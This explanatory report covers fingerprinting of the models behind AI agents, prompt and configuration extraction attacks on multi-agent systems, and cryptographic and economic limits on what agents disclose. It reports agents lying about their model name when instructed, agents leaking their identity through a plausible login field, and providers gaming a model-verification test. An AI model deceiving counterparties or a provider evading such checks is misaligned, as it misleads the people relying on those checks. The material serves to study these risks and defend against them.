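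Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website's owner can identify the model behind a visiting agent. They had agents built on 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, with two sets of tasks for each site. A small script in the page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. They trained a classifier on labelled visits and used it to identify the model behind new ones.

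The study's results are F1 scores, which are high for a model only if the classifier recognises most of that model's visits and rarely attributes other models' visits to it. Guessing among 14 models would score about 7%. The headline figure of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, and the lowest score was 45%.

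The agents differed most in their timing, such as how long they waited before the first action and how much their pauses varied. Models that did the task better were not clearly easier or harder to recognise. Longer visits made agents much easier to recognise, with the average F1 score rising from 27% after ten recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% for complete visits. An agent that orders its leather quickly and leaves therefore reveals much less than one that browses the whole catalogue.

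These fingerprints depend heavily on the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated two of the task sets with six models in a second harness:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | F1 score (guessing: 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | The same harness | 80% to 83% |
| One harness | The other harness | 10% to 21% |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 74% to 81% |

Classifiers also did poorly on websites they were not trained on. One trained on Wikipedia visits scored only 30% on Amazon visits, and one trained on Amazon scored 26% on Wikipedia. This gives little protection to an operator that uses a popular harness, because a site owner can download the harness, run it with every model on its own site and train on the results. An operator with a private harness is better protected, since nobody else can produce labelled examples from it. However, the study covered only two harnesses, so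 it did not test whether a classifier trained on many public harnesses could recognise models inside a private one.

Unfamiliar models are also harder to detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier could separate its visits from those of known models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest to recognise when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four task sets. A site owner may therefore mistake a new model for a familiar one.

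### Asking an agent questions

A service can learn more by asking the agent questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the "prove you are human" test with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red.

One such answer cannot distinguish two models that both prefer blue, but answers to several questions can. Suppose that in 50 trials with seven colours, model A picks blue 48 times and model B picks it twice. CAPTA adds one to each colour's count so that no answer has a probability of zero. It therefore estimates the probability of blue as 49/57 (86%) for model A and 3/57 (5%) for model B. An agent running A is about 16 times as likely to answer "blue" as an agent running B. A matching answer to a second, independent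 question with the same split raises that ratio to about 267.

CAPTA identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials with ten questions. Yan and colleagues then tested seven models in four harnesses, using the same reference answers for all four. Accuracy was 94.1% after one round of ten questions and 99.7% after three rounds. A harness largely determines how an agent clicks. It can also influence which colour the model prefers, but to a lesser extent. In OpenClaw, which adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, CAPTA recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% of the time after one round, but 96.5% after three.

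Changing the harness to avoid recognition therefore works much better against a site that only watches than against one that asks questions. Using an obscure model also works less well against CAPTA. With 20 of the 25 models known, it flagged about 90% of sessions from the other five and correctly identified about 95% of sessions from the known ones.

The questions are also cheap. Yan and colleagues put the cost of preparing the whole system at $485 and the cost of adding a new model at $5 to $17.

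CAPTA fails if the agent refuses to answer, but none of the 28 combinations of model and harness refused. Yan and colleagues discuss refusal without testing it, and suggest mixing the questions with genuine access tests so that an agent has to cooperate. A harness that could tell the two apart might answer the preference questions at random, leaving no preference to measure. A timber supplier could still insist on proper answers before giving a quote, and the furniture maker would have to decide whether to provide them to get the oak.

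### Recognising an agent that hides its name

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studies servers under attack by AI agents. The defender wants to know which model and harness are behind an attack, but sees only the requests and commands that reach the server. Similarly, a timber supplier dealing with a stranger's purchasing agent sees only the messages the agent sends.

On the two servers that collected written text, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, mostly because the servers required a model name and the agents often gave the true one. Writing style alone identified the model in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the server and on whether the harness and task were new to the classifier. With style alone, the right model was among the top three guesses in 54% to 78% of runs, which may be enough for an attacker who can try three different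 prompt injections.

Agents don't always identify themselves this accurately. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models what they were, only 8% of the replies were correct. The attacking agents may have done better because they could look up the name in their harness's settings.

Pasquini and colleagues then told agents built on six models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, which made their declarations almost useless. Their writing still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. Both of these figures are well above the 36% to 54% in the larger experiment, which suggests that this test, with a single task, was easier. An honest operator would tell its agent to decline the question instead of lying, but this test did not cover that.

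Harnesses can also be recognised by their behaviour, such as how long a command can run before the harness stops it. In a separate experiment, fixed rules based on such behaviour identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. One of the four ran only with Claude Opus 5, so for that harness the experiment can't fully separate the harness's effects from the model's.

### Listening to encrypted traffic

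Someone on the network between a user and an agent can see the size and timing of encrypted messages, even though they can't read them. An agent that searches the web sends a burst of data, pauses and sends another, while one that draws a picture sends nothing for a while and then sends a large file.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used these patterns to tell 50 agent applications apart, with an average F1 score of 87% (*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*). They identified the application, such as a research assistant or a diagnosis tool, but not the model it ran on. An eavesdropper could therefore learn that the furniture maker had started using a customs agent.

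They also showed that the agents a person uses can reveal that person's line of work. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, the right occupational group out of 12 was among the top three guesses 74% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 49 real people, the figure was 69%, based on which agents they preferred to use.

| Observer | What the observer has | What it identifies | Result |
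|---|---|---|---|
| Website owner (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | Clicks, scrolls, keys and timing | One of 14 models | Average F1 of 73% to 79% in a known harness |
| Service that asks questions (Yan and colleagues) | Ten answers | One of 25 models | 99.0% correct |
| Server under attack (Pasquini and colleagues) | Writing style only | One of 15 models | 36% to 54% correct |
| The same server, with declared names | Writing and declarations | One of 15 models | 90% to 92% correct |
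| Network eavesdropper (Zhang and colleagues) | Size and timing of encrypted data | One of 50 applications | Average F1 of 87% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the candidates and conditions differ. But observers who could give the agent something to respond to learned more about its model than those who could only watch it.

### Defences and retraining

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to disguise agents' timing by adding random delays between actions, and the classifier's accuracy fell sharply. When they retrained it on delayed visits, it regained most of its accuracy by relying more on where agents clicked and which keys they used.

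Giving every agent the same browsing instructions failed in the same way. In a test with four models, the instructions reduced the F1 score from 92% to 44%, but retraining raised it to 96%. Each model seems to have followed the instructions in its own recognisable way.

Retraining the classifier takes about three seconds. Collecting new labelled visits takes longer and requires the observer to reproduce the defence. A private defence that changes weekly could therefore work better than these results suggest, though nobody has tested one against an observer who keeps adapting.

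A harness could also enforce uniform behaviour, for instance by acting at a fixed pace and always clicking the centre of a button. A fixed pace alone would not be enough, because in a test with three models, a classifier that ignored timing still scored 70% to 74%, when guessing would have scored 33%. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test a harness that standardised everything.

Agents that deal through A2A have a simpler option, since they don't need to click anything. The furniture maker could use ordinary software to turn its agent's decisions into fixed fields, such as "oak, $900,000, payment in 60 days", and send them at regular intervals. The supplier would still see the decisions, but not the model's prose or natural timing. The fixed fields would make it harder to explain an unusual order, and the software would have to refuse any quiz like CAPTA's.

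Traffic defences work on similar principles. Zhang and colleagues list adding dummy data, batching messages and smoothing the flow, all of which use extra bandwidth or add delay. They consider a full evaluation an open problem.

A partial disclosure can also help someone fingerprinting the agent. If an agent proves that its model is one of five on an auditor's list, an observer can ignore every other model. In the browsing experiment, the average F1 score was 74% to 78% with 14 candidates, 85% to 88% with six and 90% to 92% with four. A long list of approved models therefore protects an operator much better than a short one, as long as the listed models behave alike.

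### Extracting the hidden configuration

An attacker may want the operator's instructions more than the name of the agent's model. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider could extract from systems of cooperating agents. The outsider knew only the system's general purpose, could send it requests, and saw only the last agent's answer.

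The researchers tested the attack on 810 systems they had generated. On average, it succeeded 87% of the time for the agents' prompts and task instructions, and 92% for the system's structure, meaning how many agents it has and how they are connected. The researchers also set up systems on two commercial platforms, Coze and CrewAI. The structure was again easy to recover, but the attack obtained only 59% of the tool details on Coze and 54% on CrewAI.

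Existing defences helped only a little. The researchers tried marking outside text as data, repeating the task after it, and warning the model about hostile users. On a strict measure of how closely the extracted system prompts matched the originals, these lowered the score from 0.62 to between 0.46 and 0.48. Two detection methods missed 82% and 72% of attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that these defences were designed for single agents and do little about hostile text passed between agents.

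The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may resist better. In a related 2026 experiment, Pasquini and colleagues used a published prompt injection to ask agents built on five models for their model's name, and got no true answers in 30 runs. Every agent recognised the text as an injection. But when the server requested the same name in what looked like a routine login field, the agents gave it in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers did not try to extract prompts or tools, and agents attacking a server may be unusually suspicious. Still, the result suggests that training a model to resist obvious attacks does not stop it from answering a plausible question.

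An operator should therefore assume that the other side may eventually read anything in its agent's prompt. The safest place for a secret is a separate program that gives the agent only the answer it needs, as in Gopalakrishna's design for the credit line.

### Using fingerprints to check a claim

The signals that reveal an undisclosed model can also confirm that a provider is using the model it declared. Suppose the furniture maker pays a provider for an expensive model to maintain its ordering software, but suspects the provider has switched to a cheaper one. The furniture maker could look for the expensive model's fingerprint without asking the provider for a certificate or attestation.

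Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, built LIDAR to identify the model behind a coding agent. It gives the agent three small tasks, each in two versions. In one version, for example, the first test run fails for a temporary reason. LIDAR records whether the agent looks for the cause or just tries again, whether it checks its work, and what it does when a test contradicts the written instructions. It turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with 15 earlier sets from each known model in the same harness.

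LIDAR identified the correct model from 24 known models in 91% to 99% of checks, depending on the harness. LLMmap, an older method that relies on a model's written replies, was correct in 45% to 57% of checks in the same harnesses.

A provider might also substitute a model that LIDAR has never seen. Wang and colleagues tested this with 16 known models and four unknown ones from the same families:

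| Harness | Known model correctly identified and accepted | Unknown model wrongly accepted as a known one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 76% | 15% |
| OpenHands | 71% | 12% |
| mini-swe-agent | 73% | 12% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the risk to a customer checking a particular claim. If LIDAR misidentified the substitute as a known model other than the one the provider advertised, the claim would still fail.

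A failed check is much weaker evidence than a passed one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers use an unknown substitute, and LIDAR accepts 73% of honest providers and 13% of dishonest ones. About 694 honest providers and six or seven dishonest ones pass, so a pass is right about 99% of the time. About 256 honest providers and 43 or 44 dishonest ones fail, so only about one failure in seven comes from a dishonest provider. The furniture maker should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone. A stricter setting reduced the acceptance rate for dishonest providers to 2.5%, but also reduced the rate for honest ones to 59%.

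These rates assume that the provider isn't trying to fool the test. Simple disguises had little effect in a trial with six models. Instructing the model to hide its identity left accuracy at 100% in OpenCode and lowered it from 97% to 92% in mini-swe-agent. Rewriting the agent's final answers had no effect, because LIDAR relies mostly on what the agent does before it answers.

More determined cheating remains untested. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, which showed that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. A provider could more easily cheat by recognising LIDAR's published tasks and sending those to the expensive model and everything else to the cheap one. The customer could counter this with secret tasks that resemble its normal work, but each would need new reference runs.

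LIDAR also requires the customer to run the harness itself. The timber supplier can't do that with the furniture maker's purchasing agent, so it would have to rely on something like CAPTA's questions. But the purchasing agent could forward those questions to the model it claims to run and use a different model to negotiate. The answers aren't tied to the model that makes the deal, whereas an attestation can be. Fingerprinting is therefore useful for spot-checking a provider that has no reason to expect it, but it is a poor basis for deciding to ship $900,000 of oak to an unknown buyer.

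### What withholding can protect

Whether a fact stays secret depends largely on whether it affects what the agent does. Suppose the purchasing agent receives only confirmation from the bank's program that the credit line is at least $1 million. The agent will then behave the same way whether the line is $1.1 million or $2.4 million, so no classifier can learn the difference from its behaviour, however much data it collects. The model the agent runs on is harder to keep secret because it influences every sentence the agent writes and every choice it makes.

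| Fact | How it affects the agent's behaviour | Protection from withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact credit line | Not at all, if the agent never receives it | Strong |
| Contract with another supplier | Only if its terms are in the agent's instructions | Strong if they are not |
| Spending limit | It determines which offers the agent can accept | Partial, since a series of offers can reveal a budget |
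| Instructions and tools | They guide most of what the agent does | Weak if outsiders can send it free text |
| Harness | It sets timing, time limits and the form of actions | Weak for a popular harness, probably better for a private one |
| Model | It influences nearly everything | Weak against anyone who can ask questions |

None of these studies observed two agents making an ordinary deal. Pasquini and colleagues came closest because one of their servers used A2A, but its visitors were there to attack it. In a better experiment, agents built on about 20 models would buy goods from one another over A2A, in both public and private harnesses. The sellers would try to identify the buyers' models from the messages alone. Some buyers would use fixed message formats or refuse unrelated questions, and the sellers could retrain their classifiers in response. A few models would be new to the sellers.

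The experiment should then test whether identifying the buyer's model does any harm. Some sellers would be told the true model, others would get the classifier's guess, and the rest would be told nothing. The researchers could compare the prices the buyers paid and how often they obeyed an injected instruction. If buyers did equally well in all three groups, operators could stop worrying about the model's name and concentrate on their limits and instructions. Cost should not be an obstacle, since Lugoloobi and colleagues spent only $680 collecting visits from their second harness.

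## How much do the answers, refusals and requests themselves reveal?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, but that may be exactly what the other side wanted to know. Gopalakrishna writes that an agent checking a trade learns "exactly one bit", that the order is within the client's cap. The reply is a single yes or no, but how much the agent learns from it depends on what it expected beforehand.

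### What a yes or no is worth

Information theorists measure learning in bits. An answer that rules out half of the possibilities is worth one bit, and an answer that leaves a fraction p of equally likely possibilities is worth −log₂ p bits. Gopalakrishna's system stores orders in cents as 32-bit numbers, which allows about 4.29 billion values, and his $10 million cap is 10⁹ cents. If every value were equally likely, the answers would be worth this much:

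| Answer | Probability | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| Within the cap | 23.3% | 2.10 |
| Above the cap | 76.7% | 0.38 |
| Average | | 0.78 |

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but an unlikely one can reveal much more. If 99% of a firm's orders are within the cap, a "yes" reveals 0.01 bits and a "no" reveals 6.6. Gopalakrishna's proving program produces no proof for an order above the cap, so the risk agent learns the most when it gets no proof.

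The number of bits an agent discloses doesn't measure the harm done by disclosing them. In the leather example, the supplier gains 2.3 bits by learning that the furniture maker is among the fifth of buyers who will pay $120 a hide, and it can use them to raise the price by up to $29 a hide. Two bits about the furniture maker's credit line might cost the furniture maker nothing.

*OreProof* (2026), a system for tracing critical minerals, measures leakage as the share of confidential attributes that an outsider could infer from public blockchain data. A mining company would find this easier to interpret than a figure in bits. But it can miss partial leaks, because an outsider who has narrowed a value from 41 candidates to two has not yet inferred it. The result also applies only to one specific kind of attacker, as any such measurement must.

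### Finding a number with yes-or-no questions

A verifier that can choose its own thresholds can find a hidden number by halving the range with each question. For a whole number between 0 and 1 billion, 30 questions are always enough, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Each cap check takes roughly 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to verify, so the whole search takes less than half a second of computing.

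The timber supplier needs far fewer questions. If it knows that the credit line is a multiple of $100,000 between $1 million and $5 million, there are 41 possible figures:

| Is the line at least... | Answer | Figures left |
|---|---|---|
| $3.0 million? | No | 20 |
| $2.0 million? | Yes | 10 |
| $2.5 million? | No | 5 |
| $2.2 million? | Yes | 3 |
| $2.3 million? | Yes | 2 |
| $2.4 million? | Yes | 1 |

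Even if every proof in this exchange is perfectly zero-knowledge, six suppliers could each ask one question and share the results without any of them looking unusually curious.

### Limiting the questions

One remedy is to have a third party fix the thresholds. Gopalakrishna's governance team does this inside a company by signing each one. Between companies, a credit insurers' association might publish three thresholds, at $250,000, $1 million and $5 million. These divide all credit lines into four bands, and no number of questions or colluding suppliers can reveal more than the band, which carries at most two bits of information on average. However, a supplier that needs $1.2 million has to settle for the $1 million threshold or demand the $5 million one. The association also has to keep revisions rare, because each new threshold can further narrow the range of the same hidden credit line.

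A supplier may not want to publish its rule. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how someone can use zero-knowledge proofs to commit to a hidden rule and later show that the outcome followed from it. A supplier that committed to one threshold this way could keep it secret but could not change it from question to question.

A question budget doesn't require agreement on thresholds. Three answers would leave the supplier with five or six possible figures out of 41. But a supplier could get more answers by opening more accounts or asking its friends, so the budget should cover all questions about the credit line, whoever asks them. The program that holds the credit line would record every threshold it has answered for anyone, and repeating an old answer wouldn't count against the budget while the line stays the same. However, a rival could then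 deliberately use up the budget, leaving the furniture maker unable to prove its credit to a real supplier.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't work with sound proofs, because the agent can't prove a false statement. The bank could instead subtract a random amount of up to $500,000 from the number before it signs the commitment. A proof that the reduced figure is at least $1 million still guarantees that the real figure is at least $1 million. If a full search found a reduced figure of $2.1 million, the supplier would know only that the line was between $2.1 million and $2.6 million.

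This protection can make buyers just above the threshold fail. A buyer with a line of $1.2 million would fail the $1 million test 60% of the time. The bank also has to keep the same random amount until the line changes. If it drew a new one for every letter, anyone who collected enough letters could closely estimate the real line from the highest figure.

### What silence reveals

If limits on questions don't protect a fact well enough, the agent can refuse to answer. But refusing also reveals something when other agents who could refuse choose to answer.

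Suppose five agents fill in customs forms, and their work is worth $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10 a form to a customer. Each can prove its quality for free. Customers can't tell the silent agents apart, so they pay all of them the average value of the silent group:

| Agents still silent | What customers pay them | Who gains most by proving its quality |
|---|---|---|
| $2, $4, $6, $8, $10 | $6 | The $10 agent |
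| $2, $4, $6, $8 | $5 | The $8 agent |
| $2, $4, $6 | $4 | The $6 agent |
| $2, $4 | $3 | The $4 agent |
| $2 | $2 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. At the end, an agent that stays silent identifies itself as the worst.

Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that even a monopolist can't hide poor quality by withholding information. In his example, a seller of boxed apples may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, a rational customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

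The same reasoning applies to a purchasing agent that chooses its own threshold. If it volunteers a proof that its credit line is at least $2.3 million, the supplier will assume the true figure is close to that. The agent can therefore give its number away, just as it can by letting a curious verifier choose several thresholds. This is another reason to let a third party choose.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a short proof of unravelling. Every seller can prove its exact quality, so none has to accept being undervalued. Customers who reason correctly don't overvalue sellers on average. Since no seller is undervalued, none can be overvalued either, so customers value each one at exactly what it is worth and nothing relevant stays hidden.

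Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to read only a few of the seller's reports. The seller then shows its best ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. An operator that presents three excellent test results out of ten should expect a careful customer to assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

### When silence stays ambiguous

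Unravelling depends on several conditions, and agents will not always meet them.

**Proof is costly.** Suppose proving quality costs $2.50 a form. The $10 and $8 agents still do it, but the $6 agent would keep only $3.50, compared with $4 if it stayed silent. The three lowest agents therefore stay silent. If the cost falls to 50 cents, everything unravels again. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) likewise find in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a positive cost does not always prevent full disclosure. A given cost can also support more than one stable outcome. At $2.50, if customers instead expected only the two worst agents to stay silent, they would pay silent agents $3, and the $6 agent would prove its quality. Bertomeu and colleagues favour the outcome in which silent agents are paid the most, which here is $4.

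**Outsiders may not know whether the evidence exists.** *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm the business. In models that build on it, outsiders can't tell a manager who has no forecast from one who is hiding a bad one. Suppose half of the customs agents have never had an audit and can't prove that they haven't. Their work is worth $6 on average, which raises what a silent agent earns to $5.14, so the audited $2 and $4 agents withhold their audits. If only one agent in ten lacks an audit, a silent agent earns $3.43 and only the audited $2 agent withholds.

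The customer may also not know how much evidence an agent has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies senders who can leave out the early part of a record, as a hedge fund might when it shows its returns. An agent with two failed orders followed by three good ones could show only the last three. A signed append-only log makes this harder, as long as the customer can check how many entries the log contains.

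Hidden tests cause a similar problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and show only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would gain from showing their results selectively, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running no others. An honest operator therefore benefits from a way to prove how many times it has taken a test.

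**The decision has only a few outcomes.** If the supplier only decides whether to ship, and requires $1 million of credit, a buyer with a $5 million credit line gains nothing by proving more than that. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines such decisions, in which a sender can withhold part of the truth. But if the supplier offered a slightly better price for every extra $100,000 of credit, buyers would have a reason to prove each step and would reveal their exact figures.

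In Grossman's example, the seller always wants the customer to think there are more apples, but a buyer doesn't want the seller to think it will pay more. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like the buyer's, in which the other side would take the whole gain if it knew everything. It finds many possible outcomes besides full disclosure, including some in which the party with the evidence is worse off than if it had none to show.

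The leather supplier, for example, earns $10 a customer by quoting everyone $90. Now suppose it offers a hide for $89 to any buyer that proves its limit is at most $90, and charges everyone else $119. The $1 discount is enough to get the low-limit buyers to accept, so the supplier can infer that any buyer that offers no proof has a higher limit. Its average profit rises to $15 a customer. The furniture maker, whose limit is $120, used to gain $30 a hide and now gains $1, although it disclosed nothing.

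One weakness of the scheme is that each company sets its own agent's limit. The furniture maker could sign a $90 mandate for this supplier and keep the $120 one in reserve. It is much harder to tailor a bank balance or an auditor's test result to one deal.

Silence is harder to interpret in practice than in these examples. In a model by Bertomeu and colleagues, each firm's cost of disclosure is private and variable. If the cost is zero for some firms and infinite for others, the model reproduces the case where outsiders can't tell who has evidence. The researchers fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that many published forecasts were bad news, which models with a fixed cost can't explain. They estimate that costs are high on average and differ a lot between firms.

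Even if an agent can prove a claim in a few milliseconds, its operator may still lose money because others know the claim is true. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) treats this loss separately, as the feature that makes information proprietary. Unravelling is therefore most likely for measures where higher is always better and disclosure does little harm, such as uptime or the share of attacks an agent blocked in a test. As more agents become able to prove these facts, customers will have less reason to excuse those that don't. The technology then helps good agents stand out, but it also takes away the average agent's option of saying nothing.

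An operator that wants its refusals to reveal nothing about the answer has to refuse without regard to what the answer is. If its agent proves its credit when the answer is "yes" and cites company policy when the answer is "no", other agents can soon infer that citing the policy means "no". The agent should decide which questions to answer before it looks at the credit figure.

### Disclosing only to agents that commit

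Besides answering or refusing, an agent could answer on the condition that the other side binds itself not to misuse the answer. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) work out how much this could achieve in principle in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

In one example, two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 1 offers a split, but doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, which a strong Country 2 rejects, and they fight. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover the location of its weak point, and Country 1 could then gain from a surprise attack. So a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out and the countries go to war, although both would prefer a settlement.

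DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a "device", a binding rule for what to do and whom to tell, which can depend on the other players' devices. For example, Country 2's device might let it admit the inspectors only if Country 1's device binds Country 1 to accept a fair split and not to launch a surprise attack. Otherwise, Country 2 reveals nothing and does whatever hurts Country 1 most.

Their main result is a folk theorem, which in game theory shows that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could expect when the others punish it and withhold their information. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Without verifiable disclosure, an outcome must also give nobody a reason to lie about private facts, which rules out some efficient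 deals.

A zero-knowledge proof could prevent the war more simply, by showing that the army is strong without revealing anything about its weak point. Conditional disclosure is more useful when the fact that makes a deal possible could also harm the party that reveals it. Suppose the furniture maker will pay at most $950,000 for the oak and the supplier will accept no less than $850,000. If both bluff, they may fail to agree. With suitable devices, each reveals its limit only to a partner committed to trading halfway between the two limits, and they trade at $900,000. Each then knows the other's limit and could exploit it in the next order, so the devices would have to cover that order as well.

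The theorem assumes that disclosures are truthful, that nobody can break a commitment and that each side can inspect the other's device. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system has these abilities, and they present the result as an ideal to aim for. The theorem also doesn't predict which of the many stable outcomes the players will reach.

They also show how ordinary programs could serve as devices. Two programs that each simulate the other to predict whether it will cooperate could do so forever. To prevent this, each program cooperates and discloses unconditionally with a small probability ε, using shared random numbers so that both do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest possible payoff, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

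In practice, the furniture maker would need an attestation that the supplier's agent runs the code it showed. The code might also contain the secret it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can read each other. The environment deletes everything if a copy tries to send out a forbidden fact.

### Cooperation from a single similarity score

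An agent that shows the other side its whole program discloses a lot. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) examines whether agents can cooperate when each sees only a single number measuring how different their decision rules are.

One example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent gets 3 points if the other cooperates, plus 1 point if it defects itself, so two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. Each operator picks a threshold for its agent. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and an agent cooperates if that difference is no higher than its own threshold.

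If both operators choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. Suppose one operator lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so its own agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other cooperates 90% of the time. The operator gains 0.2 points from defecting and loses 0.3 from the other agent's response. It ends up with 2.9 points instead of 3, so it has no reason to lower its threshold.

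Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the right difference score can support every outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Full access to each other's code allows the same range of outcomes. The score needs only two possible values, 0 and 1. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best equilibrium is unique and pays both players equally. The game must treat the players alike and let each action contribute separately to the payoffs. The score must treat the players alike, be lowest for identical copies and reveal little when it is high.

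Small neural networks trained against each other on a more complex version of the game ended up defecting against each other. When the networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to do well against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average result was a little better than halfway between full defection and full cooperation.

Language models respond to such scores too, but often for bad reasons. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, with ten trials per setting. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated by the time the score reached 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, but not at all above that.

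The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from. Some scores came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how an agent plays. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated those scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models also overestimated their similarity to another model when they judged it themselves from that model's reasoning.

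A dishonest supplier could therefore claim that its agent is 95% similar to the furniture maker's and get better terms. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify. A similarity score needs a trusted issuer and a signature, like a credit line. Even genuine scores leak information if the supplier can request many of them. It could submit one known model after another and see which scored highest, again searching for a hidden fact through repeated questions.

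### What lookups and checks reveal

An agent's requests can reveal information before anyone answers. Gopalakrishna notes that his proofs don't hide which condition an agent checked, who asked, when or how often. He names padding, batching and private information retrieval as remedies but doesn't test them.

Even the length of an encrypted message can reveal something about its contents. In one system, a proof of a minimum is 64 bytes shorter than a combined proof for a cap, and a refusal would be shorter than either. An eavesdropper could tell these apart without reading them unless the agents pad every reply to the same length. Padding adds at most a few hundred bytes.

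Hiding a burst of activity takes more traffic. To make its quiet periods look like a burst of 300 checks in ten minutes, the trading firm would have to send 30 checks a minute around the clock, or 43,200 a day, most of them dummies. Proving and verifying each check takes about 14 milliseconds, so a day's checks would use about ten minutes of processor time, and they would add up to 29 megabytes of data. That is a small load, but hiding the pattern from the gateway's operator too would fill the audit log with dummy orders.

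A firm can avoid most dummy requests by batching, for example by collecting an hour's checks and sending them in a bundle of fixed size. A timber supplier can easily wait an hour for a credit check, but a trading firm usually can't.

The verifier also has something to hide, since its questions reveal what it cares about. *COD-ssi* (2026) encrypts each field of a credential under a separate key and lets the verifier obtain the keys it wants without the holder learning which ones. The holder can limit how many keys the verifier obtains, but it can't object to a particular question because it never sees the questions.

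Revocation checks are easier to hide, because the supplier can download a status list instead of asking the bank about one letter. With one bit for each letter, a list of a million takes 125 kilobytes, so downloading it every hour uses 3 megabytes a day. If the supplier downloads the list on a fixed schedule, the timing doesn't reveal an order.

A cached list can be out of date, so the supplier might miss a cancellation for up to an hour. The list also reveals more than the supplier needs. Once the supplier knows which position belongs to the furniture maker's letter, it can keep checking that position long after the sale and learn the day the bank withdraws the letter.

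Downloading everything is less practical for a registry of agents. A registry of 10,000 records at 2 kilobytes each would be 20 megabytes, and its operator may not want strangers to copy it. Private information retrieval lets an agent fetch one record without the operator learning which one. The simplest version uses two copies of the registry, run by organisations that don't share their logs.

Suppose there are eight one-bit entries, 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0, and the agent wants the fifth:

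1. It picks a random set of positions, such as 2, 3 and 7, and sends it to the first server.
2. It adds position 5 to the set and sends the result to the second server. If 5 had already been in the set, it would have removed it.
3. Each server reports whether its set contains an odd number of 1s. The first finds one, so it replies 1. The second finds two and replies 0.
4. The replies differ, so the fifth entry is 1.

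Each server receives a random set, which doesn't reveal the position the agent is retrieving. For longer records, the servers repeat the calculation for each bit.

For the registry of 10,000 agents, each request is 1.25 kilobytes and each reply is 2 kilobytes, so using two servers takes 6.5 kilobytes in total, compared with 20 megabytes to download the whole registry. For the bank's list of a million single bits, the same method would send 125 kilobytes to each of the two servers, which is twice the size of the list. Later schemes need much shorter requests.

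The servers' work is the larger burden. For every lookup in this version, each server must combine about half of the registry, roughly 10 megabytes, to return one 2-kilobyte record. Single-server versions remove the need for two organisations that don't collude, but they replace this simple calculation with much slower computation on encrypted data.

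## Does withholding metadata weaken accountability?

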